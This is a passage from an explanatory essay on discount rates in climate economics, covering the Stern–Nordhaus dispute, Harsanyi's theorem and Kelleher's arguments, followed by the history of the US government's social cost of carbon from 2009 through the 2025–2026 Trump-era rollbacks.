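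Broome, who advised the Stern team, wants the social welfare function to measure goodness alone. Kelleher reads Stern's function the same way, but reads Dasgupta as wanting a function that covers every moral consideration. Stern and Dasgupta each argued for "the" discount rate without noticing that they might be ranking futures for different purposes.

The best test of the difference is Kenneth Arrow's argument that a δ of zero demands too much of people alive now. Greaves reports Arrow's calculation that, under plausible-looking conditions, the present generation would have to save more than two-thirds of its income. To see where such figures come from, suppose that the return on capital, r, is always 5 percent, the population is constant and there is no technical progress. By the Ramsey rule, consumption on the top-ranked path grows at (r − δ)/η. For consumption to grow by 1 percent, people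 must add 1 percent to their capital, and their income is 5 percent of their capital. They should therefore save a share of income equal to (r − δ)/(η × r).

| Parameters | δ | η | Share of income saved on the top-ranked path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |
| Zero δ, moderate η | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1.5% | 2 | 35% |
| Zero δ, high η | 0 | 3 | 33% |

With a δ of zero and an η of 1.5, people would give up two-thirds of their income for descendants who, a century later, would be more than 26 times as rich. Greaves thinks the objection is stronger here than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give most of their money to the poor, because here the poorer people make the sacrifice.

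For Broome's purpose, the result is no reason to change δ, because the path ranked highest by a function that measures only goodness may be the best outcome even though nobody has a duty to bring it about. People may have a right to keep more of their income, and a government can take account of that right once it has the ranking. But if a function covers everything that matters, its ranking must reflect any limit on how much people must sacrifice. If such a function ranks 67 percent saving highest, it is wrong, at least for those who find that demand unreasonable.

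Raising δ is only one way to lower the required saving. According to Greaves, Dasgupta and some others concluded instead that η should be higher. As the table shows, an η of 3 reduces saving about as much as Nordhaus's parameters do, without discounting later well-being. Faster technical progress would also lower the required saving.

Using a positive δ to protect the present generation has a drawback. At 1.5 percent, it gives people living 200 years from now less than half the weight of people living 150 years from now, although neither group is being asked to spare us anything. Greaves reports a related criticism that, if people are permitted to favour themselves, it would be better to keep the function impartial and add the permission separately. This suggests that even someone who wants to consider everything may not want to combine it all in one discounted sum.

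Kelleher's article *Pure Time Preference* deals with δ and sets aside the dispute between descriptivists and prescriptivists. According to its abstract on Kelleher's Cambridge page, philosophers have usually attributed to economists a methodological commitment that economists need not accept. After considering three further objections, he concludes that pure time preference "might still be defensible under certain circumstances". He ends with another argument that, if sound, would be decisive against its current use in much of economics. Mintz-Woo credits him with pointing out that a positive δ may reflect a limit on what present people must sacrifice, rather than a view that well-being matters less simply because it comes later.

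### Harsanyi's theorem as a foundation

Kelleher's preferred foundation for ranking futures also keeps the ranking separate from the final decision. Harsanyi defended adding up well-being to compare outcomes, but he denied that this covered all of morality. He thought it missed the duty of intellectual honesty, for example.

His theorem has two main conditions. First, each person's preferences and the social ranking must obey expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Second, if one person prefers gamble A to gamble B and everyone else is indifferent, the social ranking must place A above B. Together, these conditions imply that the social ranking orders gambles by a weighted sum of everyone's utility. Equal weights, and hence a δ of zero, require a further premise of impartiality. Koopmans's axioms are a less neutral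 starting point for deciding whether δ should be zero, because Broome has argued that one of them is biased against future well-being.

The theorem creates a problem for prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Suppose their social welfare function uses the square root of each person's well-being. One person can have a well-being of 0.36 for certain, or toss a coin for 1 or 0. She prefers the toss, which gives 0.5 on average. If the analyst takes the square roots of the possible results and then averages them, the toss scores 0.5 and the certain option scores 0.6. The social ranking then favors the certain option, against her preference, even though the choice affects nobody else.

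The analyst could avoid this by averaging first and taking the square root afterwards, but that function can lead an official to choose an option knowing that she will judge its result worse than the option she gave up. Suppose that two people can either have 0.36 each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. The toss scores 1.41 and the certain option 1.2, so the official would choose the toss. But whichever way the coin lands, the result will score only 1.

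Kelleher and Wagner suggest that an economist who accepts Harsanyi's conditions could use his simple sum to rank outcomes and leave extra concern for the worst off to policymakers. That works only if policymakers know that the ranking omits this concern. In the short piece that Zeringue published, Kelleher says that climate economists who discuss foundations at all are likely to cite other utilitarian theorems.

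### Can moral theory supply the numbers?

Mintz-Woo agrees with Kelleher that an analyst can rank futures by well-being and add rights or justice as limits afterwards, but he sees no need to distinguish types of descriptivism as finely as Kelleher does. His own guide may not need those distinctions, since it concentrates on choosing parameters for the Ramsey formula. They matter more to someone deciding whether to use market rates at all. For example, harm to third parties defeats the opportunity-cost argument, but it doesn't show that interest rates inaccurately reflect what savers want.

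His larger challenge is to prescriptivists generally. He agrees that choosing δ and η involves moral judgment, but he doubts that moral theory can supply numbers for them. Few moral principles imply a specific number, and most philosophers have no training in how changing the number affects a policy. He would give more weight to the preferences of people who know the relevant subjects well.

This objection is stronger for η than for δ. Impartiality between generations implies that δ should be zero, plus whatever allowance the risk of extinction requires, but no comparable principle determines η. Even an economist who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises has to work out how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer.

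## The United States government's social cost of carbon

American officials had to estimate the monetary cost of climate damage before anyone had settled how to choose η. In 2007 the Supreme Court required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. A year later a federal appeals court ruled that agencies had to assign a monetary value to carbon emissions. It accepted that a range of values might be reasonable, but held that the value of cutting emissions "is certainly not zero". The Obama administration formed an interagency working group in 2009, and the group published its first estimates of the SCC in 2010.

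Agencies use the SCC as a threshold. If a rule for refrigerators avoids carbon dioxide emissions at a cost of $30 a ton, its climate benefits exceed its costs when the SCC is $50 a ton but not when it is $5.

### One formula, many values

In *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*, Kelleher writes the SCC's ratio of welfare losses as a formula, in which the baseline is the path without new climate policy:

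SCC = [W(baseline) − W(baseline with one more ton emitted now)] / [W(baseline) − W(baseline with one dollar less consumed now)]

Suppose that consumption per person starts at $10,000 and grows by 1 percent a year, and that an extra ton emitted today does $100 of damage a century from now and no other harm. By then people will consume about $27,000 each. With δ at zero and η at 1, a dollar counts 37 percent as much for them as for people today, so the SCC is $37. Raising η to 2, with the same climate science and economic forecast, lowers the SCC to $14.

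A prioritarian function would give a lower SCC than a utilitarian one with the same η and δ, because the people harmed are better off than we are. The economists Humberto Llavador, John Roemer and Joaquim Silvestre prefer to rank paths by how the worst-off generation fares. In the simplest version of that view, the extra ton in this example wouldn't change the score, since the worst-off generation is the present one. Kelleher says an SCC is of little use with rankings of this kind, because they don't weigh one generation's losses against another's gains. He also holds that an SCC can identify the "optimal" policy, in the sense of the one to choose, only if it comes from a function that covers every relevant moral consideration.

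Federal agencies have used discount rates between 2 and 7 percent for their central calculations. Some of these rates come from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis.

| Discount rate | $1,000 of damage in 100 years, valued today | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $138 | EPA's central rate, 2023; Circular A-4, 2023 |
| 2.5% | $85 | Interagency group's lowest rate, 2010 |
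| 3% | $52 | Interagency group's central rate; Circular A-4, 2003 |
| 5% | $7.60 | Interagency group's highest rate |
| 7% | $1.15 | Circular A-4, 2003 |

### The interagency group's method

The group used three models of the climate and the economy, including Nordhaus's DICE, and five forecasts of a world without new climate policy. For each combination, it added a ton of carbon dioxide and ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing at random how strongly temperature responds to the gas. This produced 150,000 streams of yearly damage. The group discounted every stream at 2.5, 3 and 5 percent and reported the average for each rate. It also reported the 95th percentile of the results at 3 percent.

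Kelleher gives the 2010 central value as $23.80 for a ton emitted in 2015, in 2007 dollars. By the 2015 update it had risen to $36, within a range of $11 to $105. The Obama administration used the estimates to justify its Clean Power Plan, which limited emissions from power stations.

The group defended its reliance on market rates partly by appealing to the Kaldor-Hicks test. According to Kelleher's Georgetown paper, the group argued that the market rate "would govern the returns potentially set aside today to compensate future individuals". It acknowledged limitations but called the descriptive approach the "most defensible and transparent". Kelleher takes this as proof that some officials hold Goulder-Williams descriptivism, so his objections to the compensation test apply to them.

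The group also supported its 5 percent rate by arguing that many people borrow on credit cards at high interest, and that the analysis should give "some account" to the rates they accept. Kelleher rejects this kind of private borrowing as evidence of public values. The group's description of these borrowers as "credit-constrained" further weakens its argument, because the high rates may show only that they could not borrow more cheaply.

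In 2017 a panel of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the method at the group's request. It objected to constant rates because the five forecasts had different growth rates, and by the Ramsey formula a faster-growing economy should have a higher discount rate. Kelleher agreed with the panel on this point. With the formula, the rate can fall as growth slows. But the panel also wanted rates to match the interest rates that consumers face over the next several decades, so his objection to inferring social values from private behaviour also applies to its advice.

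### Growth after climate damage

Kelleher and Wagner found that the panel misapplied the Ramsey formula. The g in the formula is growth in consumption, but the panel's recommendation and its worked example used growth in output, meaning gross domestic product per person before climate damage. Warming makes the two diverge, because consumption grows more slowly than output when heat and floods destroy a growing share of what the economy produces.

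The panel's example set δ at 1.1 percent and η at 0.88. With output growth of 2.2 percent, the formula gives a discount rate of 3.04 percent. To correct it, Kelleher and Wagner assumed that each degree Celsius of warming costs 1.2 percent of output. In their hotter scenario, temperatures rise by 5 degrees by 2100, so the loss reaches 6 percent. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Between 2015 and 2100, output per person grows to 6.36 times its starting level.
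2. After the 6 percent loss, consumption per person reaches only 5.98 times its starting level.
3. That is growth of about 2.13 percent a year instead of 2.2 percent.
4. The discount rate becomes 1.1 + 0.88 × 2.13, or about 2.97 percent.

Damage of $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $79 in 2015 at the panel's rate and about $83 at the corrected rate. The value of earlier damage changes less, and Kelleher and Wagner calculate that the correction raises the social cost of carbon by 3.4 percent, counting damage up to 2100.

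The effect grows with η, because the formula multiplies any error in the growth rate by η. With a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 4, the correction raises the SCC by as much as 13 percent in their examples. These figures are illustrative and rely on a damage estimate from a study of the United States alone. The correction also depends on warming taking an increasing share of output over time, because a constant 6 percent loss would lower consumption every year without changing its growth rate.

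DICE already uses growth after damage, so Kelleher and Wagner were criticizing the panel's advice, not climate models in general. In most of their cases, the correction matters far less than the choice between discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, which the first Trump administration addressed.

### How $51 became $1

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the interagency group and told agencies to follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4. It called for two discount rates. The 3 percent rate represented how consumers trade present for future consumption, and the 7 percent rate represented the average return on private investment. Using 7 percent and counting only damage inside the United States, the EPA arrived at a central SCC of $1. The last Obama-era figure had been $51. (Kelleher notes that the two figures use dollars of different years.)

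Kelleher's chapter focuses on the 7 percent rate. His objection to discounting at private returns holds even if 7 percent is the right return on capital. The 2003 circular itself acknowledged the method he prefers, which counts the consumption lost from displaced investment as a cost. Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin had set out this method in 1972.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a rule costs $100 and displaces an investment that would have paid its owners $7 a year indefinitely, which they would have spent as it arrived. At 3 percent, those payments are worth about $233 today. Under Dasgupta, Sen and Marglin's method, the rule passes if it prevents at least about $4,500 of damage 100 years from now. Under discounting at 7 percent, it would have to prevent nearly $87,000. The higher threshold would make sense only if the owners reinvested every payment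 at 7 percent for a century. Both calculations leave out any pollution from the displaced investment, and counting it would lower the $4,500 threshold.

*Eight priorities for calculating the social cost of carbon* (Wagner, Anthoff and colleagues, 2021) gives figures that help to separate the two Trump-era changes. Kelleher and eight co-authors wrote the article to advise the incoming Biden administration. It puts the Obama-era SCC at about $50 for a ton emitted in 2020 and the Trump-era estimates at $1 to $7. It also says that more than 85 percent of the damage from a ton emitted in the United States occurs abroad.

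| | Damage worldwide | Damage in the United States only |
|---|---|---|
| 3% discount rate | about $50 | about $7 |
| 7% discount rate | about $7 | about $1 |

The lower left figure is an inference that assumes the American share of damage is the same at both rates. On that assumption, each change alone divides the SCC by about seven, and the two together divide it by about fifty.

In his chapter, Kelleher called the 7 percent rate "a significant mistake from the standpoint of both economics and ethics" and left the restriction to domestic damage for others to discuss. The 2021 article rejects both the rate and the restriction. It argues that a domestic figure undervalues emissions cuts and ignores how countries affect one another, and that including those interactions brings even a purely national estimate back to nearly $50.

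### Lower rates and a higher estimate

Wagner and colleagues advised the Biden administration to restore the 3 percent rate first and then consider going lower. Interest rates on safe investments had fallen by a percentage point or more over three decades, and most experts they cited favoured rates of 1 to 3 percent for benefits a century away. They also urged officials to draw on ethical arguments wherever regulations allowed. The evidence from interest rates is descriptive, so the practical recommendation Kelleher had joined did not rest on ethics alone.

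Uncertainty about growth also supports a lower rate for distant years. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 2 or 4 percent. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth either $138 or $20 today, for an average of $79. A single rate of about 2.6 percent would give the same result, even though the average of the two rates is 3 percent. The equivalent rate gets closer to 2 percent as the damage gets further off. The authors added that the discount rate should be higher if climate damage turns out to be worst when people are rich, and lower if cutting emissions helps mostly in bad times, as insurance does.

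In 2023 the EPA published a new central estimate of $190 a ton, using a starting discount rate of 2 percent. It also published estimates of $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. Friedman, a journalist, contrasts the $190 figure with $42 under Obama and less than $5 in Trump's first term. The EPA let the discount rates vary with economic growth, as the National Academies had recommended, but chose the starting rates largely from market evidence.

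The budget office revised Circular A-4 the same year. It replaced the 3 and 7 percent rates with a default of 2 percent and told agencies to adjust a rule's costs if the rule displaced investment. This is close to the method Kelleher had defended as an alternative to the 7 percent rate.

*Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy* (Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Kevin Rennert and others that put the mean SCC at $80 with a 3 percent discount rate and $308 with a 1.5 percent rate. If the EPA's models would also have given about $80 at 3 percent, the EPA's lower discount rate accounts for more of the rise from about $50 to $190 than the newer research on damage does.

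Changing the discount rate within one model can nearly quadruple its SCC, but Guerriero and colleagues report another team's finding that different discount rates account for 25 percent of the variance between published estimates. Both can be true because studies also disagree about how much damage warming does and how the climate responds.

Guerriero and colleagues also examined a database of 515 studies with original SCC estimates. Around 60 percent of the studies from the 2000s reported results for more than one discount rate, but more than half of those from 2015 to 2025 used only one. Readers of a study that uses one rate cannot see how much its result depends on the choice of discount rate, which divided Stern and Nordhaus.

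### The end of the uniform estimate

President Trump reversed the Biden-era changes when he returned to office in January 2025. In one executive order, he disbanded the interagency group, which Biden had revived, and withdrew its documents. In another, he directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version.

In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, declared in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the government no longer maintained a uniform estimate of the harm from greenhouse gases. He instructed agencies to consider emissions only as far as their governing statutes plainly require, to consider normally only effects inside the United States, and not to put a dollar value on those effects. Clark expected the exceptions to be "few to none", and for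 these the 2003 circular applies, with its 3 and 7 percent discount rates. If an appeals court holds that a statute requires a dollar figure, the agency should consult the Justice Department about its options under the doctrine of nonacquiescence, by which agencies decline to follow some appeals court rulings in other cases.

Clark justified the policy by listing uncertainties, among them future growth, future population and "what appropriate discount rates to use". He argued that uncertain dollar figures would mislead the public when agencies compared them with more concrete costs. The discount rate is a serious source of uncertainty, since it alone can change an estimate several-fold, but future damage has a positive value at every rate in the government's range. An agency that adds up a rule's costs in dollars but omits its climate benefits treats those benefits as worth zero, which is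 more extreme than using even the 7 percent rate. Guerriero and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty and ask economists to state their value judgments openly.

The EPA has said that ending greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks saves Americans over $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, found that this figure includes none of the limits' benefits. She writes that, by one of the EPA's own calculations, ending the limits could cost billions.

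The administration continued to repeal climate rules through the autumn of 2026. On October 1 the Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress, issued its notice on the EPA's partial repeal of carbon standards for power plants (GAO, *Environmental Protection Agency*). Later that month the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). The EPA has also proposed to end its own authority over greenhouse gases from coal and gas plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cruel Disregard for People's Health*. If it succeeds, a future administration could not restore limits on those emissions just by choosing a new SCC.

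### Four concepts in two families

Kelleher argues in his 2025 book, published in the same month as Clark's instructions, that the SCC is really four concepts, each for a different task in climate economics. Two come from social choice theory, which ranks outcomes, and two from general equilibrium theory. The two pairs are mathematically identical.

Kelleher had already distinguished four concepts in a May 2023 talk aimed at the Climate Impact Lab, a research group that estimates climate damage. The lab's team had proposed to justify its SCC by the veil of ignorance, a philosophical device in which people judge a policy without knowing whose life they will have. In *Social Costs of Carbon and the Veil of Ignorance*, Kelleher (2023) tried to persuade the team to adopt another framework, which he said would still provide a unified approach to discounting, inequality and risk. He also stressed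 the need to be clear about comparing one person's utility with another's. Ranking outcomes by total well-being requires such comparisons, but identifying an efficient market outcome does not.

Kelleher's earlier work shows how one calculation can serve different purposes. An SCC calculated from a ranking function on the baseline path gives the benefit of avoiding one more ton of emissions. Calculated on the path the function ranks highest, it gives the tax that would bring the world onto that path if every emitter paid it. In his 2024 account of general equilibrium, a similar sum gives the tax for one efficient outcome among many. An official cannot tell from the dollar figure alone, such as $50 a ton, which of these it represents.

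The interagency group's estimate is hard to place in either family. The group measured damage from the baseline, as someone ranking small changes would, but took its discount rates from existing markets rather than from an efficient path.

Kelleher argues in the book that no SCC captures every ethical consideration relevant to climate policy, but that governments can and should use at least some of the four concepts. The 2021 article recommends the SCC for judging small interventions, such as emissions rules for a single sector. It describes the SCC as ill-suited to setting an economy-wide carbon tax meant to reach net-zero emissions by a given date, because the SCC measures the harm from one additional ton and such a policy would cut emissions by billions of tons. A government with that goal can choose the target on other grounds, as Britain has done, and look for the cheapest way to meet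 it. It can still use an SCC to evaluate individual regulations.
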